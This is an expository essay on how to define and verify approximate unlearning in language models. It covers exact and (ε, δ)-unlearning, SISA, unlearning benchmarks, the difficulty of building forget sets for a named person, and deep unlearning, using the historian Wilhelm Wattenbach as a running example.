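# Defining approximate unlearning in language models: what it means for a model to know less about a named entity

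## What does it mean to ask a language model to forget someone?

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen data from a model after training. The data may be a medical record, a copyrighted novel or instructions for making a weapon. With a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece, the request is often to forget a subject, such as a named person, a book or a company. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 180 papers and lists the lack of a strict and consistent definition among the field's open challenges. Researchers have proposed many ways to make a model forget, but there is much less agreement on how to tell whether one has worked.

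In 2014 Mario Costeja González won a case against Google Spain, which had to delist search results about his past financial difficulties. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, gives people a right to have their personal data erased. A firm that keeps its users' data in a structured form can comply by finding the records and deleting them. Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025), in *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*, point out that complying is much harder once the data has been used to train a neural network. Ken Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, describes how research on unlearning began with deleting a user's data and expanded to copyrighted text, toxic content and dangerous capabilities, and how requests began to name a "concept" or a "fact" instead of a set of training examples. Unlike Costeja González, who wanted certain links removed,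 a person who wants a language model to forget them wants knowledge removed, and nobody can list the places where the model stores it.

### How a model arrives at a birthplace

*Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes Wilhelm Wattenbach among the 100 lesser-known people in its unlearning benchmark. Wattenbach was a German historian of the Middle Ages and a professor at Heidelberg and later Berlin. One example input is "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in 1819 in the town of", and the correct continuation is "Rantzau", which is in Holstein.

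A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, x, it computes a score z(v), called a logit, for every token v in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

p(v | x) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(w)), with the sum running over all tokens w.

Suppose, with invented numbers and treating each town as one token, that only three continuations matter: Rantzau with a logit of 5, Berlin with 2 and Hamburg with 1. The exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, so Rantzau gets roughly 94% of the probability. If someone then changes the model so that Rantzau's logit falls to 1 and the other two stay the same, Rantzau drops to 21%, Hamburg also has 21%, and Berlin rises to 58%. The altered model will give the true answer about a fifth of the time and a false one otherwise. These probabilities don't settle whether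 it has forgotten where Wattenbach was born.

The logits depend on the model's parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers. During training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and compute a loss at each position, then shift every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. If "Rantzau" follows Wattenbach's name in a few training documents, those small shifts raise its logit in similar contexts later. Fine-tuning continues this process on a finished model, with a smaller and more deliberate choice of texts. Gradient ascent, which Qiu and colleagues treat as a basic method of unlearning, is fine-tuning with the sign of the loss flipped, so that each step makes the chosen text less probable. Much of what is called unlearning in language models is some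 form of fine-tuning.

### No row to delete

Deleting Wattenbach's row from a database of historians would delete what the database held about him, but a language model has no such row. It passes its internal representation of a name through a stack of layers, each with its own parameters. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested which layers are needed to recall a given fact. They used two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, with 2,000 prompts for each, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". At the position of the name, they fed some layers the signals for a different person, such as Bill Gates, and checked whether the model still answered "German". If it did, those layers were not needed to recall the fact. The remaining set averaged about six layers in Llama and eight in Qwen, often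 with gaps between them.

When Hochman and colleagues searched deeper into the model, they also found a different set of layers that could produce the same answer, for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. An intervention that breaks one route to a fact about Rantzau may therefore leave another intact. The researchers do not know whether the models normally use these deeper routes or whether they are left over from training, but even an unused route may still work. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) adds evidence that a model draws on different parameters for the same fact when the task changes.

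Some evidence points the other way. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched for single neurons that respond strongly and steadily to one entity however the prompt is worded. They found one for Barack Obama in Qwen2.5-7B. Multiplying its activation by −3 cut a normalised score for recall of facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. The same treatment selectively reduced recall for 131 of 200 popular entities, though the effects were weaker in the other six models.

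Yona and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, replacing the name with a placeholder "X". On 109 questions that the model could answer when it saw the name, activating the person's neuron at the placeholder put a correct answer among the five most likely next tokens 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% for another person's neuron. So although the first result looks rather like a row, a neuron that can bring back several different facts about a person is easier to understand as a way to reach those facts than as the place where the model keeps them. The intervention changed the model's activity while it ran but not its parameters. Wattenbach is also not a popular entity.

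### What "knowing" a birthplace amounts to

Aslam and colleagues use "know" in a functional sense, in which a system knows X if and only if it has encoded X in a way that lets it retrieve, reproduce or act on X under appropriate conditions. Saying that a model knows something in this sense need not credit it with beliefs. A model that completes the sentence about Wattenbach with "Rantzau" retrieves the fact. A model that picks him out when a user asks which of five historians came from Holstein may be acting on the fact, even though the word "Rantzau" never appears.

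A great deal then hangs on which conditions are appropriate. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, offer two answers, both in terms of observable behaviour. They put each question q to a model eight times and let g(q) be the share of correct answers among those that a grader could mark as right or wrong. For a fact f they then define:

- The model **encodes** f if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one task q that recreates the setting in which the model probably met the fact. For Wattenbach, that could be an encyclopedia article cut off just before the word "Rantzau".
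- The model **knows** f if g(q) > 0.5 for every question q in a set of four: two that ask for the birthplace in different words, and two that go backwards from the place to the man.

If a model scores 8 out of 8 and 7 out of 8 on the first pair, then 1 and 0 on the second, by this standard it does not know where Wattenbach was born, but it would be odd to say that it had forgotten.

Such gaps are common in models that have not undergone unlearning. Calderon and colleagues tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The models encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% when they had to answer without reasoning. When they could reason first, they recalled 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly.

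The difference between "at least one" and "every" matters when someone claims that a model has forgotten a fact. A single failed question shows that the model does not know the fact in this strict sense. To show that it does not encode the fact, the model would have to fail in every suitable context, and a tester can try only some of them. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model may encode a fact that their tasks miss. A failed question is therefore weak evidence that anything has been removed from the model.

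### The terms of a request

Definitions of unlearning usually start from the training data. The *forget set* is the part of the data whose influence should be removed, or texts standing in for that part. The *retain set* is the rest of the data or, more loosely, the texts and facts on which the model should not change. A *retrained model* is one trained from scratch with the same procedure on the data without the forget set. A procedure achieves *exact unlearning* if the models it produces have the same probability distribution as retrained models. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, so two runs on identical data produce different models. *Approximate unlearning* changes an existing model so that it comes close, in some stated sense, to a retrained one. Some approximate methods have a proven bound on the remaining difference, but most of those used on large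 language models do not.

A document about a person can also contain facts that the model should keep. Liu, Zhang and colleagues want the model to forget Wattenbach but still know that Rantzau is in Holstein. Their benchmark uses Wattenbach's Wikipedia page, which mentions both, as the document to unlearn from. Defining the target as everything on that page would therefore require the model to forget the fact about Rantzau too.

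Requests also differ in scope. An *instance-level* request lists the facts to be forgotten. *FAME* (2025) gives the example of a user who wants a model to forget their contact details or employment history but doesn't object to it keeping the rest. For Wattenbach, such a request might cover only his birthplace, Rantzau. An *entity-level* request covers everything the model knows about him, including his birthplace, his chair at Heidelberg, his guide to the sources of medieval German history, and anything else about him in the training data. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) defines the target as the union of all facts about each entity, and what the model should keep as the training dataset minus those facts. However, the dataset consists of texts, so facts can't simply be subtracted from it.

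The union is easy to define but hard to list in full. As *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) stresses, nobody can specify in advance everything a real model holds about an entity, so researchers first have to construct a forget set to represent it. Qiu and colleagues report that researchers usually do this by generating sample texts about the entity, then unlearn those texts. This turns the entity-level request back into a list of texts, and *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) cites earlier tests in which many methods behaved as they would for an instance-level request.

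### Five candidate definitions

For a large language model, the retrained model is seldom available for comparison, because retraining costs too much and outsiders cannot see the data. Researchers have therefore judged success by other standards, and call the result "unlearning" whichever standard they use. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of that word, objects that "unlearning" covers interventions meant to give different guarantees. For example, a method designed to block disclosure can pass the standard tests on a forget set without removing that set's influence from the model. In Wattenbach's case, "the model has forgotten him" could mean any of the following.

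1. Nobody can distinguish the model from one that developers trained from the start without the texts about Wattenbach.
2. The model continues a sentence about Wattenbach as a model that had never read about him would, naming whatever town such a model would guess.
3. The model is uncertain about the facts of his life, and spreads its probability over many towns where it used to favour one.
4. The model does not tell anyone where he was born, whatever its parameters may still hold.
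5. The parameters no longer contain the information, so that no rewording of the question, further training or inspection of the model's internals can bring it back.

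## What does retraining without the data guarantee?

The first of the five definitions compares the altered model with one trained without the texts about Wattenbach. Many different models fit that description because training involves chance. Training starts from random parameters and processes the texts in small random batches, and when many processors share the work, even the order in which they finish can affect the result. If two models are retrained on the same data and then prompted for Wattenbach's birthplace, one might output Berlin and the other Hamburg.

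What retraining gives, then, is a probability distribution over models. Write A for the training procedure, D for the full data and F for the forget set. A(D \ F) is a random draw from the models that training without F can produce. An unlearning procedure U takes the trained model A(D) and returns an altered one. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, call U exact if, for every forget set F,

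U(A(D), F) has the same distribution as A(D \ F).

This is a strong guarantee. Whatever someone does with the unlearned model, whether they question it, train it further or examine its internals, their chance of learning where Wattenbach was born is the same as with a retrained model.

The definition applies to procedures but is easy to misapply to a pair of models. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, point out that two models may have different parameters after learning from the same data, or the same parameters after learning from different data. Showing that an unlearned model's parameters are near or far from those of one particular retrained model therefore proves little.

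### A procedure that is its own proof

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed an exact unlearning method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which takes less computation than retraining from scratch. Suppose a developer has a million documents and uses 20 shards of 50 slices each, as in their main experiments.

1. The developer divides the documents at random into 20 shards of 50,000, with each document in one shard only.
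2. A separate model learns from each shard. The 20 models exchange no information during training.
3. Within a shard, the developer trains on the first slice of 1,000 documents and saves the parameters, then continues on the first two slices together and saves again, and so on up to all 50.
4. To answer a question, the 20 models vote, or the developer averages their probabilities. The voting rule must not itself learn from the training data, or it too would have something to unlearn.

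If a document about Wattenbach is in slice 31 of shard 7, the developer deletes it and retrains that shard's model from the parameters saved after slice 30. The other 19 models were never trained on the document. As Liu puts it, "The algorithm is the proof", so nobody has to test the result to know that the document has no influence on it. However, the guarantee is only that the result matches a 20-model ensemble trained on the remaining documents, which may be much worse than a single model trained on all of them.

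For one request, sharding cuts the work by a factor of 20. Slicing can cut it by up to another factor of 25.5 if the document is in the last slice. Bourtoule and colleagues measured much smaller gains for several requests. SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for eight requests on a dataset of purchases, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 requests on images of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a harder image-recognition task, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a model pretrained on other data reduced this drop in accuracy to about two points.

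This scheme is awkward to apply to a named person. If 50 documents mention Wattenbach and are spread randomly over 20 shards, on average only one or two shards will contain none of them, and the developer must retrain the other 18 or 19 models. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops saving time at about three requests per shard. A developer who can predict requests can group the relevant documents beforehand, but few people could have predicted a request from Wattenbach's admirers or detractors. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) adapts SISA to image classifiers that must forget a whole class of images, where labels already identify the images to remove.

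SISA can also reduce the quality of language models, because much of a large model's ability comes from training on a great deal of data at once, and each SISA model gets only a fraction of it. Liu considers this the main drawback, though he thinks recent work on merging separately trained models makes sharding worth reconsidering.

### How close is close enough?

(ε, δ)-unlearning relaxes the requirement that the two distributions be identical. Let O be any set of models. In the version that Georgiev and colleagues give, both of these inequalities must hold for every O and every forget set:

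P[unlearned in O] ≤ e^ε · P[retrained in O] + δ

P[retrained in O] ≤ e^ε · P[unlearned in O] + δ

For example, O could be the set of all models that complete the sentence about Wattenbach's birth with "Rantzau". Suppose that 3% of retrained models do so by a lucky guess, and that δ = 0. With ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105, so the share of unlearned models that name the town must be between about 2.7% and 3.3%. The shares of retrained and unlearned models must be within the same factor of each other for every other set of models, including sets defined by obscure patterns in the parameters.

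A method that forgets too much can fail the second inequality. Suppose a procedure returns models just like the retrained ones, except that none of them ever names Rantzau. It passes the first inequality but fails the second, because 3% of retrained models are in O, none of the procedure's models are, and any multiple of zero is still zero. Anyone who received a model that named Rantzau would know it had been retrained. Adding a δ of 0.03 would let the procedure pass. If ε and δ are both zero, the inequalities reduce to exact unlearning.

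ε also limits what an observer can find out. Suppose someone hands an observer a model after tossing a coin to decide whether it will be an unlearned or a retrained one. The odds start at 1 to 1. With δ = 0, nothing in the model can multiply those odds by more than e^ε, so the observer's confidence in either answer can never exceed e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

| ε | e^ε | Unlearned models that may name Rantzau, if 3% of retrained models do | Observer's highest possible confidence |
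|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.105 | 2.7% to 3.3% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.718 | 1.1% to 8.2% | 73.1% |
| 5 | 148.4 | 0.02% to 99.3% | 99.3% |

At ε = 0.1, the observer can do little better than guess at random. At ε = 5, the theorem still holds, but it allows nearly every unlearned model to name the town. Liu asks which values of ε are sufficient and who should decide, but neither question can be settled by the mathematics.

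Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, express the same limit through the observer's mistakes. Let FPR be the share of unlearned models that the observer takes for retrained ones, and FNR the share of retrained models that the observer takes for unlearned ones. Then, however much computing power the observer has,

FPR + e^ε · FNR ≥ 1 − δ and FNR + e^ε · FPR ≥ 1 − δ.

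If ε and δ are small, the two error rates cannot both be small.

### Close in parameters or close in answers

In these inequalities, O is a set of models, each identified by its parameter values. One could instead compare only the models' outputs. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) calls closeness in parameters strong unlearning and closeness in outputs weak unlearning. Strong unlearning implies weak unlearning, because a model computes its outputs from its parameters and that computation cannot add a difference.

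A system can match a retrained model's outputs without matching its parameters. A developer could leave the original model untouched and add a component that intercepts questions about Wattenbach and answers them as a retrained model would. Someone who can only send questions might find no difference between this system and a retrained model, but anyone with the files would still have the original model. Xu and colleagues therefore list the lack of any guarantee about internal parameters as the limitation of weak unlearning. Whether this matters depends on who can access the parameters, and anyone can once a company has published them.

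### From one record to one person

Many proofs about unlearning borrow from differential privacy. A training procedure is ε-differentially private if removing any single record changes the probability that the trained model falls in any set O by at most a factor of e^ε, up or down. As the slide deck *Machine Unlearning* by Triantafillou, Pedregosa and colleagues explains, such a procedure already provides ε-unlearning of any one record. If someone asks for a record to be deleted, the developer can leave the model unchanged, because it is already that close to a retrained one.

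The guarantee covers any single record, so it is weaker for a person who appears in many. Suppose a developer trains with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, and the data include 50 documents about Wattenbach. Removing one document may change the probability of O by a factor of up to e^0.1, and removing each further document may change it by up to the same factor again. Removing all 50 may therefore change it by a factor of up to e^(50 × 0.1), or e^5. A guarantee that limits the observer to 52.5% for each document thus allows up to 99.3% for all 50 together.

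This is a worst case, and the true difference could be far smaller. But documents about one person tend to repeat the same facts, so we can't safely assume that their effects cancel out. To get ε = 0.1 for the whole group this way, the developer would need ε = 0.002 for each document, and a smaller ε requires more noise in training. Bourtoule and colleagues object that unlearning requires a deleted record to have no influence at all, and that a differentially private procedure with ε = 0 could not learn. This follows from the same chain of steps. If removing a record never changes the distribution of the trained model, the developer can remove every record in turn, and the model trained on all the data has the same distribution as one trained on none.

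A definition stated for the whole forget set avoids the problem. If F contains all 50 documents and a procedure satisfies the inequalities for F with ε = 0.1, the observer's limit is 52.5% for removing all of them together. Somebody still has to find the documents and prove the bound for a set of that size. It is therefore worth checking whether a quoted ε applies to one record or to everything about a person. Further removal requests also weaken the guarantee. Liu notes that for methods based on differential privacy, the loss grows at best with the square root of the number of requests.

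### What the proofs assume

Most proofs of a small ε rely on a convex loss, which forms a bowl with no separate valleys when plotted against the parameters. The proofs often also need the loss to be strongly convex, so that the bowl has exactly one lowest point. Training then ends up near that point wherever it starts, and deleting a record shifts the point by an amount that can be estimated from the bowl's curvature. Bourtoule and colleagues describe a method that takes one corrective step towards the new lowest point and relies on added noise to mask the small remaining error. The method works for simple models such as linear regression.

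The loss of a large neural network has many minima, and training on a slightly different set of documents may lead to a different one. Retraining is the only known way to find out which one it would reach.

Other methods with proofs avoid this difficulty by changing how the model learns. One is SISA, which does not need a strongly convex loss, according to *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022). Another is differentially private training, which caps the effect of each example on every update and adds random noise. Georgiev and colleagues say that for large neural networks, the only methods with proofs tend to reduce accuracy significantly, require significant changes to training, or both. Liu says that treating each example separately takes too much memory when training a large language model from scratch, but is feasible for fine-tuning. Because these methods change training itself,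 they do not help a developer who receives a request about a model already trained in the ordinary way.

Papers on language models typically name the retrained model as the reference point but measure forgetting with benchmarks. In *Causal Routing for Unlearning*, for example, Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026) cite the (ε, δ) definition but say that such certificates are impractical for language models and that developers usually lack the full training data. On TOFU, one of their benchmarks, a statistical test found no significant difference between their model's outputs and those of a model that had not seen the forget set. This result is much weaker than a bound on every possible difference.

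The paper's method also shows that a model's answers can change while its original parameters stay the same. It freezes the original model and adds small modules that switch off certain neurons when a question touches on the forgotten subject. Deleting the modules restores the original model exactly, so the method falls far short of the strong definition of unlearning that the paper uses to introduce it. The method may still be acceptable for a developer who never releases the model files.

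### Estimating ε by experiment

If no one can prove a value of ε, researchers may be able to measure it. The most ambitious attempt was a public competition at the 2023 NeurIPS conference, which drew 1,121 teams. The organisers, Triantafillou and colleagues, trained a small neural network to estimate people's age group from photographs of their faces, then supposed that some of those people had asked for their data to be deleted. Contestants had to submit a procedure to make the network forget those people in a fraction of the time retraining takes.

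To score an entry, Triantafillou and colleagues compared 512 unlearned models with 512 retrained ones. They did not compare parameters, which would have meant working in a space with an enormous number of dimensions. They took each photograph in the forget set and recorded one number from every model, based on the probability that it gave to the correct age group. This produced two heaps of 512 numbers per photograph. An automated observer then tried to separate the heaps with many different cut-off points, and each attempt gave an estimate:

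ε̂ = max{ ln((1 − δ − FPR) / FNR), ln((1 − δ − FNR) / FPR) }

Suppose that, with δ = 0, the observer mistakes 10% of the unlearned models for retrained ones and 20% of the retrained models for unlearned ones. The two logarithms are about 1.5 and 2.1, so the estimate of ε is 2.1. The organisers kept the largest estimate for each photograph, since unlearning has to withstand the best attack. They converted this estimate into points, which halved with each 0.5 increase in ε, then averaged the points over the forget set and reduced the result if the model had become less accurate on other faces.

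According to Liu, the winning entry scored about 0.12 and a simple baseline about 0.06. Even retrained models scored only about 0.19, far below the top of the scale, probably because picking the best of many cut-offs for each face will reveal some difference between any two finite samples. The estimates are useful for ranking methods but should not be read as the ε in the definition.

These estimates can also make unlearning look better than it is. An attack can only establish a lower bound on ε, subject to sampling error, so ε may be large even when an attack fails, because a better attack might succeed. The observer here used only one number per photograph, so the result concerns weak unlearning at most. All 512 unlearned models also came from a single original model, although the definition averages over the randomness in training the original. The organisers later repeated the comparison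 with newly trained originals and found that the single-original set-up had underrated the winning team's method.

In these experiments, the retrained models predicted the correct age group for 85.6% of the photographs in the forget set, although they had not been trained on them. They could do this because people generally look their age. A model that got all of these faces wrong would be easy to tell from a retrained one. The aim is to make the model as wrong as it would have been without the data. Georgiev and colleagues point out that this target is unknown and varies from one example to the next. Methods that push the loss up on the forget set therefore overshoot on some examples and undershoot on others.

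Some tests of unlearning do not use a retrained model. They check whether the unlearned model treats forgotten examples the same way as examples it never saw. Georgiev and colleagues observe that a model reduced to random guessing would pass, since it treats all examples alike. Their own measure compares the unlearned model's outputs with those of a reference distribution of models. They allow any useful reference distribution that does not depend on the forget set, even one from a different training procedure. This relaxation is sensible, because a person asking for deletion cares that the model does not depend on the documents, and cares little how the developer would otherwise have trained it.

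Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that approximate unlearning is pointless if checking it takes more computation than retraining would. Training hundreds of comparison models is feasible for a small network that classifies faces, but not for a large language model.

### An observer who kept the original

The observers so far receive one model and know nothing about the original model it came from. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues, 2025) defines unlearning by a harder test, adapted from cryptography. An adversary chooses the training data, receives the original model and the code for training and unlearning, and then names a forget set. A challenger prepares one unlearned model and one retrained model and hands over both in random order. Unlearning succeeds only if the adversary can tell which is which with no more than a negligible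 advantage over chance.

Four existing methods did badly when the researchers tested them on an image classifier, with 128 trials for each setting. The adversary was right more than 60% of the time at every size of forget set, and every time when the forget set was an entire class of 5,000 images. One way to tell the models apart was to measure how far each candidate's outputs had moved from the original model's, because the unlearned model's outputs had generally moved much less than the retrained model's. Another was to look for unusually low memorisation of the forget set, because several methods had pushed a standard measure of it below the level of a model trained without those images.

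One of the four methods has an (ε, δ) certificate. With 1,000 images to forget, the adversary beat this method 100% of the time at every noise level the researchers tried. They explain that this need not contradict the certificate, because a model can be within the permitted distance of the retrained models and still be on the side nearest the original.

Brimhall and colleagues also prove that when training is random, no deterministic unlearning method can pass. The adversary runs the method on the original model and checks which candidate is identical to the result. Three of the four methods they tested, including the certified one, are deterministic, so tuning cannot make them pass.

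Failing this test doesn't show that a model retains anything from the deleted data, though passing it would be very strong evidence that the model does not. SISA is an example, although the researchers did not test it. An adversary who holds the original ensemble would win every time by noticing that one candidate shares 19 of its 20 models with the original. But those 19 models were never trained on the deleted document, so the adversary has detected that the candidate descends from the original, rather than a trace of the data.

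The adversary's powers are plausible, since anyone who downloaded an open model before its developer altered it has the original. Brimhall and colleagues concede that few real attackers would also have the full training data. They suggest that where attackers can't get the original model, certified removal with a tight enough bound may be a workable alternative.

### Forging

Examining the finished model cannot always prove to a person who asked for deletion that it took place, because different datasets can lead to exactly the same model. Liu gives the example of fitting a straight line to points that already lie on one. For the points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), the fitted line is y = 2x with or without the third point, so nobody can tell from the line whether that point was in the data.

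Something similar can happen in a neural network. Each update depends on the combined gradient of a batch of examples, the direction in which the batch pushes the parameters. If the gradients of other examples add up to the same push, training on those examples instead produces the same update. Researchers call deliberately making such a substitution "forging". A company that trained on the documents about Wattenbach could in principle present a list of batches that leads to the same parameters but contains none of those documents.

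The definitions still hold despite forging, because they describe how a procedure behaves, not what can be proved from a single model. But forging limits what anyone can check afterwards. As Liu notes, even exact unlearning may be impossible to audit from the parameters alone. With SISA, the evidence lies in the procedure, provided, as Bourtoule and colleagues specify, that the developer implemented it correctly. An auditor would have to inspect the code, the saved states and the record of which documents went into which shard, and would need some reason to believe the record is genuine.

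## Why is that guarantee hard to apply to a named entity?

Retraining removes the influence of a forget set that somebody has already chosen. A request to forget Wattenbach contains only a name, so the developer has to choose which texts go in the set. The guarantee holds for any set, even one that leaves out half of what people have written about Wattenbach.

### Every text that contains the name

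The simplest rule selects every document in the training data D in which the name occurs:

F = {d in D : "Wattenbach" occurs in d}.

A computer can apply this rule without any judgement. Suppose it meets these five invented documents:

| Document | Informative about Wattenbach? | In F? |
|---|---|---|
| First half of an encyclopedia article on him | Yes | Yes |
| Second half, in a separate file, which refers to him only as "he" | Yes | No |
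| Letter about "our friend from Rantzau, who now teaches at Heidelberg" | Yes | No |
| Russian review of his work, with his name in Cyrillic letters | Yes | No |
| Long biography of another historian, with Wattenbach in one footnote | Barely | Yes |

How much the omissions matter depends on the question. If a model is retrained without F, its training data doesn't contain the string "Wattenbach", so a question that uses the name gives it little useful information. But the training data still includes the letter, so the model might still answer "Rantzau" when a user asks where the Heidelberg professor came from.

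When a footnote in someone else's biography mentions the entity, deleting the whole biography removes hundreds of pages about the other person. Deleting only the footnote keeps those pages, but the developer then has to decide how much of the surrounding text to delete with it. Each choice gives a different forget set, and so a different distribution of retrained models.

A longer list of names helps up to a point. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) had to merge names such as Lily Evans and Lily Potter, which belong to the same woman, when they mapped the relationships in the Harry Potter books for *Making LLMs Truly Forget*. But no list of names covers descriptions like the one in the letter, and a rule broad enough to catch them soon catches too much other text.

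*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this point with Spiderman. A developer could remove every copyrighted picture of him and still leave photographs of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween. Removing everything to do with comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue and the human form might work, but the model would lose far more than Spiderman. The definition of unlearning doesn't specify where to stop between these two extremes.

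Outsiders can't apply any of these rules because they can't see the training data. Choi, Rim and colleagues (2024) write in *OPT-OUT* that even with full access, it would be extremely hard to isolate the texts relevant to one entity. They use Wikipedia pages as a substitute.

### A forget set made by questioning the model

Another substitute is text generated by the model itself. *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* tests a simple version in which the model writes questions containing the entity's name, answers them, and then checks its answers several times. The question-answer pairs that it consistently confirms become the forget set.

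To measure how much such a list misses, the researchers needed entities for which they had a complete list. They used TOFU, a benchmark of 200 fictional authors with 20 question-answer pairs each, and fine-tuned the open model Llama2-7B-Chat on all the pairs. An author's 20 pairs were therefore the model's only source of information about that author. They ran each of five unlearning methods twice, once on the complete list and once on 20 pairs the model had generated, and tested the results on the complete list.

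The gap was widest for a version of negative preference optimisation (NPO) that also trains on a retain set. NPO lowers the probability of each listed answer relative to the original model. Before unlearning, the model gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.99. Unlearning the complete list cut this to 0.03, but unlearning the self-made list cut it only to 0.51. The benchmark's forgetting score was 0.53 with the complete list and 0.09 with the self-made list. The researchers suggest that current methods concentrate on the listed items and generalise poorly to the model's other knowledge of the entity.

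The choice of list mattered much less for a method that trains the model to refuse, but under either list, that method left the true answers with more than a third of the probability.

With the list kept at 20 pairs, replacing more of the model's own pairs with genuine ones increased forgetting under most methods and did no extra harm to the model's other abilities. Making the list longer also increased forgetting, but with most methods it damaged those abilities. Longer lists also took more rounds of questioning to build. A list of 20 pairs took about 6 rounds and scored 0.31 for similarity to the complete list, on a scale that runs up to 1. A list of 40 took about 36 rounds and scored 0.41.

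These results may not carry over directly to a historian whom a model learned about during pretraining. The same study found that unlearning damages knowledge from fine-tuning more easily than knowledge from pretraining.

*From Anchors to Supervision*, from April 2026, extends the idea with a system called MAGE. The person making the request supplies only a name, or a short description if the name is ambiguous. The paper's reasons are that someone who wants private facts erased shouldn't have to send the developer a file of them, and that a file from a stranger might contain someone else's data.

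1. It asks the model about the person ten times and extracts the names and events in the answers. An item stays if it appears in at least two of the ten.
2. It repeats the questioning from each item it kept, always in connection with the person, and goes at most two steps out. The result is a network in which stronger links join items that the model often mentions together.
3. It takes random walks through the network and has the model write a question for each link, with the person as the answer. For Taylor Swift, one question asks which artist released "Blank Space" in 2014.
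4. It collects questions about neighbours from walks that avoid the person. One of these has Ed Sheeran as its answer. Some unlearning methods use these questions to protect nearby knowledge.

The researchers compared forget sets on a benchmark of famous people, averaging the results over eight people. With NPO, MAGE's questions cut Llama-2-7b-chat's score on the people to be forgotten from 0.68 to 0.33, while questions that GPT-4o had written from Wikipedia pages cut it to 0.37. Given only a name, MAGE therefore produced questions that worked about as well as those based on Wikipedia. However, the score on neighbouring knowledge also fell, from 0.69 to 0.40. A different method that also trained on the neighbour questions kept that score at 0.58, but lowered the score on the people to be forgotten only to 0.49.

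On TOFU, MAGE recovered facts such as an author's birth year, genre and awards, but missed the author's gender and parents' occupations, which do not come up as names or events.

Unlearning worked about equally well regardless of what share of the items in MAGE's forget set were true. The researchers used GPT-4 to mark each item as true or false, then built sets ranging from 0% to 100% true items. They suggest that matching what the model tends to produce matters more than whether the items are true.

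This makes the connection with retraining very loose. If F consists of questions that the model has just written, F was never part of D, so removing it changes nothing, and the unmodified model would satisfy the literal definition of exact unlearning. The questions can only stand in for training texts that nobody has identified, and no theorem relates the questions to those texts.

### Facts that follow from other facts

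Suppose the developer does have the training data and can find every text that states a certain fact. Even then, deleting those texts may not be enough. Consider three linked facts:

- **A**: Wattenbach was born in Rantzau.
- **B**: Rantzau is in Holstein.
- **k**: Wattenbach was born in Holstein.

Suppose a developer is asked to remove k, so they delete every text that states k and retrain the model. This is exact unlearning of those texts, but the new model has still learned A and B, and may work out k from them when someone asks.

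Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, propose a stricter standard. Let K be the set of facts that the model holds before unlearning, and R a set of rules for deriving new facts. One such rule is that a person born in a place was also born in the region containing it. The deductive closure Ω(K, R) contains the facts in K and everything that follows from them in any number of steps. If a method removes the set U, it has *deeply* unlearned k when

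k is not in Ω(K \ U, R).

Removing only k fails, because k still follows from A and B. Removing k and A passes, and so does removing k and B. Both sets are minimal, because putting any fact back would make k derivable again, and the definition doesn't favour either one. But for a request about Wattenbach, removing B would be a mistake, since the location of Rantzau is a fact of geography.

Deep unlearning and retraining are therefore different targets. A model retrained without the texts that state k can fail the deep unlearning standard, and a model that meets it by forgetting where Rantzau is can be easy to distinguish from a retrained one.

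Wu and colleagues measured how well four unlearning methods could meet the deep standard. They invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, wrote 48 rules of kinship, and fine-tuned four language models on the facts. They then tried to remove 55 facts, one at a time, such as that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. That fact follows if Xavier Ross is both her husband and Wyatt's father.

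For each attempt, they calculated recall and accuracy. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removes, using whichever minimal set gives the highest share. In the Wattenbach example, a method that removes only k has a recall of 0.5. Accuracy is the share of all other facts that the model keeps.

No method achieved 0.8 on both recall and accuracy. The highest accuracy at a recall of at least 0.8 was 0.77, so the model lost almost a quarter of its other facts to forget one. Removing the target fact alone did far less damage, partly because family facts are so closely connected that deeply unlearning one can require removing more than ten.

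Real inferences are often less certain than those about kinship. Someone who attends a company's board meetings and signs its executive decisions is probably, but not certainly, in charge. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, account for such weaker evidence by calling a fact unlearned to level γ if a capable judge, given everything the model still holds, rates how inferable the fact is at no more than γ.

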